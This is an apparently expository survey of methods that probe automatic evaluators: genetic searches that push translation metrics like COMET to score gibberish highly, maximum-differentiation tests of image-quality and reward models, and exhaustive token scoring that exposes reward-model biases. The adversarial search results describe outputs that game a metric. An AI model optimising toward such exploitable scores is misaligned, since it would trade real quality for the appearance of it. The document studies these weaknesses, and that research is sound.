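One Czech sentence in the test set says that a chef killed a model. The best starting translation under reference-free COMET was "Model was killed by chef.", with a score of 0.280. The search changed it to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the COMET score to 0.639 but lowered the UniTE score from 0.697 to −1.225.

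Other sentences changed in similar ways. For example, "It is intimate." became "Npaktos intimate", and its score rose from 0.640 to 0.811. Jon and Bojar observe that reference-free COMET gives high scores to texts with added adjectives, rare words and names, and that the search almost always dropped the punctuation. They wonder whether the metric favours long translations or specific ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, since "Npaktos intimate" has fewer words than the sentence it replaced.

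The word list must explain part of the pattern. Most entries in a large English word list are rare, so a search that draws from it at random will propose mostly rare words, and its output will contain many of them even if rarity doesn't affect the metric's scores. The examples show that reference-free COMET doesn't penalize "molluscan" in a sentence about a chef, but they don't show whether it scores rare words higher than common ones that are equally wrong. A controlled test like Amrhein and Sennrich's could settle this by inserting both kinds of word into the same translations.

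Minimum Bayes risk selection has the opposite tendency. Jon (2024), in *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?*, notes that it disadvantages rare words because few of the other samples contain them. Jon and Bojar also tried this kind of fitness, scoring each text against the starting translations instead of the human reference. With BLEU as the metric, the search returned a new text for fewer than 10% of sentences, because the text most similar to all the starting translations is usually one of those translations. With reference-free COMET, which ignores the other translations, 99% of the returned texts were new.

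Reference-based COMET's failures were subtler. In one source, a man goes cycling in Moravia with friends. The best starting translation had the wrong place, "Moray", and the search changed it to "Christiania". COMET's score rose from 0.831 to 0.946, while UniTE's fell from 0.583 to 0.065. A reader would probably call the two translations about equally wrong, in which case both scores changed too much.

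Jon and Bojar also tested whether an unrelated message could pass a quality check. Some translation services use a reference-free metric to decide whether a customer can receive a translation without human review. When the source was the Czech sentence for "It is intimate.", an advertisement for investment funds scored 0.400, while the translation system's output, "He's intimate.", scored −0.069. The system's output is a weak comparison, because the correct translation, "It is intimate.", scores 0.640 elsewhere in the same paper. A service with a strict threshold would have rejected both the advertisement and the system's almost correct translation.

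### One metric as the judge of another

Jon and Bojar chose UniTE because it was recent, correlated well with human ratings and came from a different team than COMET. They admit that the two metrics probably share weaknesses, since their designs and training data are similar. Shared weaknesses make the count of adversarial texts too low, because UniTE also overrates texts that exploit them. UniTE's own mistakes can make the count too high, as the cycling example suggests.

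Names are a particular worry because the search changes them so often. In the name-swapping test by Kim and colleagues, UniTE scored a translation higher against the altered reference in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for xCOMET-XXL. The odd chrF scores in that experiment are a reason to treat both figures with care, but UniTE may be worse at detecting wrong names than the metrics it is used to check.

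Jon and Bojar suggest using several held-out metrics together. This helps if the metrics' errors are independent, but not if they were all trained on the same WMT ratings. People could instead rate a random sample of the 150 results, which would take little time and would also show how often UniTE is right.

Jon and Bojar's 2024 follow-up depends less on a second metric. It searches for high-scoring translations that contain deliberately introduced errors, producing a test set of bad translations that the chosen metric overrates. Because the errors are introduced before the search, UniTE isn't needed to show that the translations are bad, as long as the search hasn't repaired the errors while raising the score.

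This gives up some of what Jon and Bojar had argued for a year earlier. They acknowledged that their search needed a lot of computation and that there were more principled ways to look for weaknesses. But they argued that a search that assumes nothing about the error can find errors that a researcher who plans what to test would miss. They compared this to deep learning, where general methods with more computation have tended to replace methods with built-in assumptions.

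The results only partly support this. The search rediscovered the weakness with names that Amrhein and Sennrich had found with far less computation. It also found that reference-free COMET doesn't penalize missing punctuation and that the reference-based version sometimes gives a higher score to doubled punctuation, which few people would have thought to test. But the search still depends on assumptions, because its word list and starting translations determine what it can find. Jon and Bojar also chose their printed examples for interest, so the examples show that a fault exists but not how common it is. For this reason, Amrhein and Sennrich's procedure is a good model. They first noticed wrong numbers while reading the chosen translations, then counted them on a whole test set, and finally measured the penalty for a single wrong digit.

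### Combining metrics in the fitness function

If a text scores well under one metric because of that metric's faults, a second metric with different faults should lower its combined score. Jon and Bojar tested this by adding metrics' scores, this time without the human reference. They aimed to improve translations, so a rise in UniTE's score now counted as a success.

The translation system's most probable outputs had an average UniTE score of 0.300. Choosing whichever of the 40 starting translations had the highest sum of reference-based COMET, reference-free COMET and BLEU raised the average to 0.369, and running the genetic search on the same sum raised it to 0.395. With reference-based COMET alone, the search reached at most 0.345.

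The search often failed on individual sentences, which the average does not show. It raised UniTE's score for 43% of sentences and lowered it for 35%, compared with choosing from the starting translations by the same sum. With reference-based COMET alone, the search raised the score for 23% of sentences and lowered it for 32%. Adding metrics reduces overfitting but does not eliminate it, because a search can still find texts that all three overrate.

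### Replacing the maximum with a target

Jon and Bojar only maximize scores. Their algorithm would also work as a search for a target score if the fitness were

$$F(h) = -\,|t - M(s,h)|$$

where t is the target. This is an extension of their method, which they did not test. No other step has to change, because the tournament uses only the order of the fitness values. With a target of 0.50, a text that scores 0.47 beats one that scores 0.54, since it misses by 0.03 instead of 0.04. Once the population reaches the target, texts that overshoot lose as well, and the population gathers around the chosen score.

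The search would then hold up to 2,000 texts close to one level set instead of a single answer. They would not be a fair sample of that set, because the tournament copies successful texts so quickly that most of the population would soon descend from a single ancestor and differ from it by a few words. Running the search several times from different translations would give more variety, as would storing every text within, say, 0.01 of the target and discarding near-duplicates. The sample would still depend on the word list as well as the metric.

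The published results happen to include two translations with almost the same score. Under reference-free COMET, "It is intimate." scores 0.6399 as a translation of its source, and the sentence about the molluscan stalkier scores 0.6389 as a translation of its own. A score of 0.64 alone therefore doesn't show whether a translation is correct or gibberish. A target-score search could collect many texts with nearly the same score for a single source, which a search for the maximum doesn't do.

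### Weaknesses of newer translation metrics

Nobody appears to have run the genetic search on the leading metrics of 2025 and 2026, but tests designed in advance have found related faults in those metrics and their immediate predecessors.

According to *Remedy-R* (2025), XCOMET still gave empty translations 73.8 out of 100 and copies of the source 82.0, although its training data include synthetic examples of empty and invented translations. Adding known failures to the training data therefore did not reliably fix them, as Amrhein and Sennrich also found for errors in numbers. *Remedy-R* presents a metric that reasons in words before scoring, and reports that it scores empty translations near zero without such training examples.

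Metrics can also overrate translations that take slang literally. For *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings from 0 to 3 for 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. One post asks how much something cost, using the character for "metre" as internet slang for money. XCOMET gave 0.880 to a translation that asks how many metres someone bought. On average, XCOMET scored translations with severe errors at 0.743 and error-free ones at 0.568. COMETKiwi's averages were 0.569 and 0.532.

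Qiu and colleagues call a translation part of a metric's blind spot if the metric scores it above 0.7 and people rate it 0 or 1. XCOMET's blind spot covers 29% of the set. The set has equal numbers of translations at each of the four ratings, so only half could fall into the blind spot, and XCOMET overrated about 59% of that half. The share in ordinary use would depend on how many translations are bad. Qiu and colleagues attribute the blind spot to literal translation, which stays close to the source's wording but loses the meaning of the slang. The averages compare different posts, so differences between the posts could explain some of the reversal.

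Large language models used as judges also did poorly on these posts. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the human ratings was 0.162 for Qwen3-235B, 0.338 for GPT-5.5 and 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Qiu and colleagues gave the much smaller Qwen3-8B short notes on the slang, its share of exactly correct ratings rose from 32% to 44%, so missing information explained some of its errors. A search guided by such a judge could find these mistranslations, but only a reader who knows the slang could recognize them as mistakes.

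Trained metrics are also less reliable on single texts than people often assume. At WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 did best on individual segments. These three reference-based metrics are not trained on human ratings. The researchers call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. A search compares single texts, so it relies on the kind of judgment at which the trained metrics did worse.

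Wrong names remain a problem, and a single wrong name is the hardest to catch. In tests by Kim and colleagues, xCOMET-XXL scored a translation higher against the altered reference in 9% of cases when the reference contained many swapped names and in 38% when it contained few. The figures for MetricX-24-XXL were 12% and 30%. Of the real references with wrong names, 87% have exactly one.

Kim and colleagues tried to solve this by combining each metric with its reference-free version. Averaging the two scores can't help in their test, because the reference-free score is the same whichever reference is used. Taking the lower of the two reduced xCOMET-XXL's figure from 38% to 21%, but mostly because the lower score was the one that doesn't use the reference in 55–80% of segments. They also tested whether a large gap between the two scores could identify a bad reference. This worked well for references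 with untranslated passages or unrelated sentences, but no better than guessing for swapped names.

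## Pairs of images that one quality model scores the same

The genetic search happened to produce a correct translation and a nonsensical one with almost the same score. Maximum differentiation competition, a method from image-quality research, searches for such pairs deliberately. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed it in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* as a way to compare two models with few human judgements. The method holds one model's score fixed and generates two images, one that makes the other model's score as high as possible and one that makes it as low as possible. People then judge which image looks better. If they easily see a difference in quality, the fixed score does not reflect it. The two models then swap roles.

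### Two images with the same squared error

Wang and Simoncelli compared two models that score a distorted image against the undistorted original. Neither is learned. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. For patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the SSIM score is

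$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

Two distortions can have the same MSE but very different SSIM scores. Suppose a patch has mean brightness 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, and variance 400. Adding 32 to every pixel only brightens the patch, and gives an MSE of 1,024 and an SSIM of 0.98. Adding random noise with variance 1,024 obscures the patch's detail, and gives the same MSE on average but an SSIM of about 0.46.

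Wang and Simoncelli searched for more extreme pairs. They added noise to a photograph, then moved along one model's level set (all images with the same score) in the direction that changed the other model's score fastest. If G₁ is the gradient of the fixed model and G₂ that of the other, the direction is

$$G = G_2 - \frac{G_2^{\top}G_1}{G_1^{\top}G_1}\,G_1$$

The subtraction removes the part of G₂ that would change the fixed score. Level sets are usually curved, so each step also needs a small correction to restore that score exactly.

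The original method needs the gradients of both models, so it is not gradient-free. It can also stop at a local optimum, so even if the final two images look equally good, a better search might have found a pair that differs visibly in quality. A visible difference counts against the fixed model even if the search missed a larger one.

In the experiment, five people, one of them an author, each judged 200 pairs of images twice. The pairs came from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At low noise, people could only guess which image was better. At medium and high noise, they agreed much more often about pairs with equal MSE than about pairs with equal SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli concluded from this that SSIM was the better model.

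At high noise, the five people disagreed widely about the pairs with equal SSIM. An even split can mean that the images look equally good, or that people see a clear difference but prefer different images. In the second case, equal scores may fairly summarize average opinion.

### Selecting pairs from a collection

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Group MAD Competition*, removed the need for gradients by selecting existing images instead of making new ones. They collected 4,744 photographs and applied four distortions (two kinds of compression, noise, and blur) to each at five strengths, producing 94,880 distorted images. They compared 16 models, four of which use the original image as a reference. The other twelve score an image without a reference, and several of these are learned metrics.

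The selection works as follows:

1. Score every image with every model.
2. Choose one model as the "defender" and group the images into levels by its scores.
3. Choose another model as the "attacker". In each level, take the images with the attacker's highest and lowest scores.
4. Ask people to compare those two images.
5. Repeat for every combination of defender and attacker.

A small example has four images in one level, which covers defender scores from 45 to 55.

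| Image | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 |
| 2 | 52 | 35 |
| 3 | 48 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 55 |

The procedure selects images 1 and 2 from the six possible pairs because their scores differ by 37 points under the attacker and only 2 under the defender. People then rate their preference from −100 to 100, where positive numbers favour image 1. An average of 60 means that people see a difference that the attacker's scores reflect but the defender's do not. An average of 0 supports the defender. An average of −60 means that both models are wrong, because people clearly prefer the image that the attacker scores lower.

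Step 3 examines every image in the level, so it always finds the attacker's largest gap, and a search failure is impossible.

Ma and colleagues used six levels per defender. Each level was about as wide as the typical standard deviation of people's ratings of one image, so two images with "the same score" could differ by up to about that much. The design produced 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs, out of about 4.5 billion possible pairs of distorted images. A larger image collection would require more computation but no more human judgements. Thirty-one people judged all the pairs and repeated 144 of them as a consistency check. They had at most two hours, or under five seconds per comparison. Ma and colleagues excluded one person for inconsistent answers.

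### From preferences to a ranking

Let sᵢⱼₖ be people's average preference for the image that attacker i scored higher, when the pair came from level k of defender j. Let nⱼₖ be the number of images in that level. Ma and colleagues calculated two quantities for each combination of models:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k n_{jk}\,s_{ijk}}{\sum_k n_{jk}}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}\,(100-|s_{jik}|)}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

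The first, aggressiveness, is high when model i as attacker detects differences that people see and model j does not detect. The second, resistance, is high when people see little difference in the pairs selected against model i as defender. In the small example, an average preference of 60 gives the attacker an aggressiveness of 60 and the defender a resistance of 40. A preference of −60 changes the aggressiveness to −60 but leaves the resistance at 40, because the defender failed to detect a visible difference in both cases. A statistical model then combines the results into one ranking for aggressiveness and another for resistance.

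MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several image scales, did best overall. Models with access to the original image generally beat those without it. The machine-learning models had done very well on the usual test databases but mostly did poorly here. LPSI, which uses a single feature and no human ratings, beat BRISQUE and DIIVINE, which use many features and are trained on human ratings. Ma and colleagues suspect that the trained models overfitted because they had too few training images to represent real photographs.

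The published charts also rank SSIM below PSNR, which orders images exactly as MSE does, although SSIM outperformed MSE in a 2008 test. Both results can be right, because the 2008 test used images made to expose the differences between two models, while the later ranking depends on comparisons with fifteen other models and on four common distortions.

*Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, includes two of the selected pairs. In one pair, both images score 30 under MS-SSIM but 53 and 13 under SSIM, and they look about equally good. In the other, both images score 30 under SSIM but 78 and 13 under MS-SSIM, and the difference in quality is obvious. People's impressions match MS-SSIM in both cases.

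The method was also used to compare four learned models that predict how beautiful a photograph is. It selected 36 pairs from more than 170,000 photographs, and 30 people each judged all the pairs in about ten minutes. The best model, a neural network called Jin16, had an aggressiveness of 0.578 against another network, Kong16, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Kong16 had an aggressiveness of 0.299 against Jin16, so even Jin16 gave similar scores to photographs that people, on average, did not find equally beautiful.

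### Evidence from equal scores

To show that a single high-scoring input is overrated, a researcher has to know what score it should have received. When two inputs have the same score, people only have to decide which one is better.

Rescaling the metric can't separate two inputs that have the same score, because if M(x) = M(y), then g(M(x)) = g(M(y)) for any function g. If people clearly prefer x, the metric doesn't measure something that matters to them. The rescaling argument is weaker for the group version, where inputs at the same level can have small differences in score that rescaling could enlarge.

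The pair may also show what the metric does not account for. Ma and colleagues tested models that predict viewers' satisfaction with streamed video, using almost 38 million clips and only 18 selected pairs. One model, Yin15, gave similar scores to a clip that played smoothly and a clip that stalled several times, so its fault may lie in how it handles stalls. A pair of photographs can be harder to interpret, because the group version may select different scenes with different distortions. The two images in each of Wang and Simoncelli's pairs always come from the same original, so they differ only in distortion.

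### Dependence on the images and the other model

Selection can only return images already in the collection. Ma and colleagues could have missed a model's serious fault on underexposed photographs, because they had removed such photographs and their four distortions did not include underexposure. The advantage of selection is that the images have distortions that occur in practice, whereas synthesized images may look highly unnatural.

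The choice of image collection also affects the ranking. Ma and colleagues ranked the 16 models on a smaller database in which every image already had human ratings, using both the group method and the conventional average error. The two sets of rankings correlated at 0.95 for aggressiveness and 0.94 for resistance. The group method's rankings on this database correlated with those on their own collection at only 0.62 and 0.73, so changing the images made more difference than changing the method. The number of levels mattered less than the images. Using one level instead of six would have required only 240 pairs, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full ones at 0.93 and 0.89.

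The other main limit is that each pair tests one model only relative to another. Suppose people would find image 3 in the small example far better than image 4. The defender scores them 48 and 51, and the attacker 58 and 55. Neither model scores them far apart, so the procedure doesn't select the pair. As with held-out metrics, adding attackers helps only if at least one of them lacks the shared weakness. A model that survives every attack may still be wrong, so Wang and Simoncelli recommend their method as a complement to conventional tests.

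Recent studies of learned image models use shortened forms of the group method. *Viewport-Unaware Blind Omnidirectional Image Quality Assessment* (2026) tests VUGA, a model for 360-degree images, on a database with existing human ratings. The ratings of pairs that VUGA scored alike differed by at most 0.4 on average. Among images that its two competitors scored alike, VUGA found pairs with differences above 1.2. Using existing ratings saves work but limits the selection to images that people have already rated.

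*SHAMISA* (2026) instead uses Ma and colleagues' distorted images, which have no human ratings, and reports the largest gaps between the attacker's scores. The gaps were smaller with the paper's own model as defender than with the competing model ARNIQA. This alone can't establish which model is better, because a large gap may come from errors in the attacker's scores.

### Sentences and reward models

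Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, adapted the idea to text. They compared nine language models by the probability each assigns to a sentence, which is not a quality score but can be tested against human judgement in the same way. Starting from a natural sentence, they repeatedly replaced words to lower one model's probability without lowering another's. One search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is less probable than the original under GPT-2 but at least as probable under ELECTRA.

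One hundred people then chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Random pairs of Reddit sentences did not separate the models, because all nine tended to give the same sentence the higher probability. Natural pairs selected because the models disagreed on them did separate them, and the altered sentences separated them further. People usually chose a natural sentence over an altered version that a model scored as at least as probable, and this was true for all nine models, including the best. Word replacement could therefore expose faults that selection from a corpus had missed.

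In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply a related selection to ten reward models. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then look for a prompt q and two answers a₁ and a₂ that maximise

$$\bigl|[A(q,a_1)-A(q,a_2)]-[B(q,a_1)-B(q,a_2)]\bigr|$$

where A and B are two reward models. Neither score is fixed. An equal-score pair with gaps of 0.5 and 0 gets a value of 0.5, but so does a pair with gaps of 0.3 and −0.2, where the models prefer different answers. Gaps of 0.6 and 0.1 also give 0.5, although both models then prefer the same answer and neither can win the comparison.

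From 1,000 prompts with five answers each, Luo and colleagues selected ten pairs of answers for each pairing of reward models, 450 in total. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better. Its choice matched the majority vote of three human researchers on 94.5% of the 200 pairs checked. The best reward model matched Claude's judgment on 91.6% of its pairs, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 24.9%. The Skywork model had done much better on RewardBench 2, a fixed set of test questions.

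These percentages are relative to the other models. When two models prefer different answers, exactly one agrees with the judge, so the average must be 50% if all the selected pairs are of this kind. The average over the ten models is 49.9%. The Skywork model's 24.9% therefore means that the judge sided with the other model in about three quarters of its disagreements with the other nine. It is only weak evidence of the model's accuracy on ordinary answers.

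Luo and colleagues also found that some reward models preferred short answers when the judge preferred detailed ones. They count this as a fault in the reward models, but it could partly be a fault in the judge. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) warn in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* that language-model judges may favour longer answers, and they used human judges to compare eight language models.

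## Scoring every one-token answer with a reward model

Luo and colleagues could select only from the five answers they had for each prompt. If answers are limited to one token, researchers can score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four of the ten are based on Google's language model Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

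Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 answers for each Gemma model and 128,000 for each Llama model. The tokens include words in many languages, parts of words, fragments of computer code, emoji and whitespace of various lengths. Each score takes a separate run of the reward model, so the ten lists took about 1.8 million runs. Jon and Bojar's genetic algorithm can use a third of that on a single sentence. Scoring every token requires the model's list of tokens but no gradients.

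### What a complete list settles

Once every one-token answer has been scored, finding the one closest to any target score takes only a lookup. Two of the ten reward models illustrate this. Both come from the same developer, one built on Gemma with 2 billion parameters and one on Llama with 3 billion. Under the small Llama model, "LIFE" scores 3.203, the next token down (".life", a piece of code) scores 3.000, and nothing scores in between. The smallest residual for a target of 3.1 is therefore 0.1. For a target of 5 it is 1.641, because the highest score is 3.359, for "freedom". If a substitution search had returned these residuals, it would be unclear whether it had missed a better answer. Scoring every token shows that they are due to the reward model rather than a failed search, though only for this prompt and for one-token answers.

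Further down the list, many tokens share the same score. The printed scores rise in steps of 1/64 to 1/16, depending on their size, as they would in a common 16-bit number format. Under the small Gemma model, the about 85,500 tokens that appear in both the Gemma and Llama vocabularies have a mean score of −5.28 and a variance of 1.96. At least half of them must therefore score within 2 points of the mean, where the format has only about 150 different values, so on average at least 280 tokens share each of those values.

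The method scores only one-token answers because the number of possible answers grows too fast with length. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so there are 256,000² ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token answers. At a thousand answers per second, scoring every one-token answer takes about four minutes, every two-token answer about two years, and every three-token answer about 530,000 years.

### Love, freedom and pieces of code

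The small Gemma model gives its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love". Not far below them is "Sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Under the small Llama model, "freedom" scores highest, and "imagination", "opportunity" and "loyalty" also score well. The lowest-scoring answers under Gemma include words for violence and cruelty, slurs and swear words, while those under Llama are mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

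The scores aren't comparable across models. The average score of a shared token ranges from −30.4 under one model to 16.6 under another. This is unsurprising, because the usual training loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the correlations were positive, but they varied a lot.

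To explain the variation, they used a regression to test whether models agreed more when they had the same base model or developer, a similar size, or a similar RewardBench rank. Similar rank was by far the best predictor, with a coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for a shared base model. This may be partly an artefact of comparing models with themselves. They measured similarity in rank as 1/(1 + difference in rank), which is 1 for a model compared with itself and at most 0.5 for two different models. A model's ranking of the answers also correlates perfectly with itself. If the regression included the ten self-comparisons, those alone would make similar rank look like a strong predictor.

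In every model, most tokens score low and a few score much higher. Under the small Gemma model, "LOVE" is about 7 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest token is only about 3 below it. Christian and colleagues consider this appropriate for a reward model, because distinctions among high-scoring answers matter most when training pushes a language model towards them. A simpler explanation is that nearly all tokens are useless as answers, and there is little reason to score them differently.

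### Asking for the worst thing instead

Christian and colleagues repeated the scoring with prompts that asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever, then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, words rated more positive scored higher, and in eight of the ten models scores rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. With "best", the slope was steeper among positive words in nine models. With "worst", negative words scored higher and, on average, had the steeper slope, although only five models showed this clearly.

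They liken the reversal to a framing effect in people. People choosing between an exciting but expensive holiday and a dull but easy one tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which to take and when asked which to cancel. The comparison is loose because those two answers conflict, as both questions are about the same decision. A good reward model should reverse its scores between "best" and "worst", since the two questions have different right answers. The experiment also shows that a model separates words more finely when they are plausible answers to the question. High scores still formed the long tail of the distribution under the negative prompt, as expected if most tokens answer neither question.

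Some tokens scored well under both prompts, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible". Each is a defensible reply to a question with no agreed answer.

Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue frequent words. They regressed the scores on how often each word occurs in English, then repeated the regression, controlling for how positive the word is, because positive words tend to be more common. The table shows how many of the ten models gave more frequent words significantly higher scores.

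| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment accounts for most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base model, since a language model learns to give common words higher probability. But the regression can't show that common words are "overvalued", because it doesn't include a measure of what their scores should be. A familiar word may be a better one-word answer than an obscure one. To establish overvaluation, people would have to rate common and rare words as answers to the same prompt.

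### Words that name groups of people

The small Llama model gives "homosexuals" the second-lowest score among about 128,000 tokens. Terms for minority groups also appear among the slurs near the bottom of the small Gemma model's list. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data, so that training for harmlessness lowers the scores of the words themselves. Hate speech classifiers have a similar problem with words such as "Muslim".

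A low score on one prompt is weak evidence of this, because the name of a group is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever and deserves a very low score as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues therefore also ranked tokens by the sum of their scores for "best" and "worst". More than half of the small Gemma model's twenty lowest tokens on this list are ordinary names for nationalities, ethnic groups, religions or sexual orientations. These names score worse than random pieces of code, though they should score about the same if they were merely irrelevant. That supports the explanation based on harmlessness training. The names include "Germans" and "Whites", so the penalty isn't limited to minorities.

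Elle reports in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models agree poorly with the opinions of several demographic groups on controversial topics. This is a different kind of group bias, and a model could have either kind without the other.

### Comparison with people's rankings

To check whether the scores were right, Christian and colleagues used an outside standard, EloEverything. This website shows visitors two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users over 7,530 items, which it combines into a single ranking with the Elo system from chess. The ten reward models scored the same items as answers to a reworded question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Many items are longer than one token, so the models scored a fixed list rather than every token in a vocabulary.

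The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 with each other. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
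|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

The human and model rankings differ most on sex and identity. "Black people" is in the top 3% of the human ranking but the bottom eighth of the models' ranking. Nature and technology are also lower in the models' ranking, and the answers at the top are mostly feelings, such as hope and happiness.

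Part of the disagreement is probably due to the website. Its users are volunteers who may not represent other people, they see pictures, and they can interpret "which do you rank higher" in many ways. The number of comparisons per item ranges from six to more than three thousand. These factors don't obviously explain why one group's name drops more than six thousand places, especially since such names also score low in the token lists.

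Christian and colleagues found that the models agreed with people more on the hundred items people ranked highest (a correlation of 0.19) than on the hundred they ranked lowest (0.08). Most models placed "The Holocaust" well above last place, where people had put it. Christian and colleagues worry that preference data are partly responsible, because raters say which answer is better and never which is worse. Both correlations are low, however. They mean that models and people ordered 60% and 54% of pairs the same way, when guessing would give 50%.

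### Whether one-token answers are a fair test

Reward models learn from much longer texts. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 training pairs in which the preferred answers average 221 tokens and the rejected ones 235. A one-token answer is far shorter, and scores at one length may not hold at another. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports a case where truncating a text sharply lowered its score, and *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models with strong overall results did much worse on long answers. Scoring single tokens also can't reveal the biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured in five strong reward models in *One Bias After Another*.

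This objection is weaker for this prompt, which asks for one word, so "love" is a proper reply and the top of the list is more trustworthy than the bottom. When a reward model is used to train a language model, it scores answers that the language model writes, and these will almost never be ".assertFalse". The score for that token therefore has little effect on training, however strange it is. Low scores for the names of groups matter more, because those words occur in ordinary answers, but a list of single tokens can't show whether the penalty persists when the rest of a sentence makes the meaning clear.

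Christian and colleagues also searched for high- and low-scoring multi-token answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. They found broadly similar patterns.

### From the reward model back to its base model

A year later, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) returned to the ten models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and asked why Gemma models favoured "love" and Llama models "freedom". In 2025 they had suggested that the small Gemma model's list reflected training for harmlessness and the small Llama model's list reflected training for helpfulness. But the developer had trained both on the same preference data, so the difference probably had another cause.

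They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst, by varying the adjective, the word "ever" and the request for a one-word answer. For each prompt, they scored two sets of words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists, rather than whole vocabularies. Agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family"). On the positive prompts, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

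These differences are relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words at the top of both model families' lists. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A dictionary of moral terms gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The negative prompts did not reverse the difference for authority, loyalty and sanctity. Gemma models ranked loyalty words higher than Llama models did even when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which doesn't fit a preference for loyalty. These words may just score higher under Gemma models whatever the question.

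Christian and colleagues then examined the language models from which developers had built the reward models. The probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion words differed in the same way, both before and after training to follow instructions. To compare entire vocabularies, they treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token, its score is

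$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The factor in front keeps tokens that both models almost never produce from ranking high. A token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9, which would place it near the top, but its weighted score is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1 but a weighted score of 0.44.

On the original prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of all the shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama model and a Gemma model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same few models, but they show that the difference isn't limited to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

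This evidence shows that the difference exists before reward-model training, but not that it persists afterward. To test that, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical settings and data. They used either about 77,000 preferences from one collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the run with 77,000, they scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps, so no change in rank could be due to luck in a search.

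The gap between the two models was widest at the first of these checkpoints, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds of training. More data reduced it further, and about 100,000 preferences removed most of it. The choice of preference collection made little difference. Public Gemma and Llama reward models from another developer still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases.

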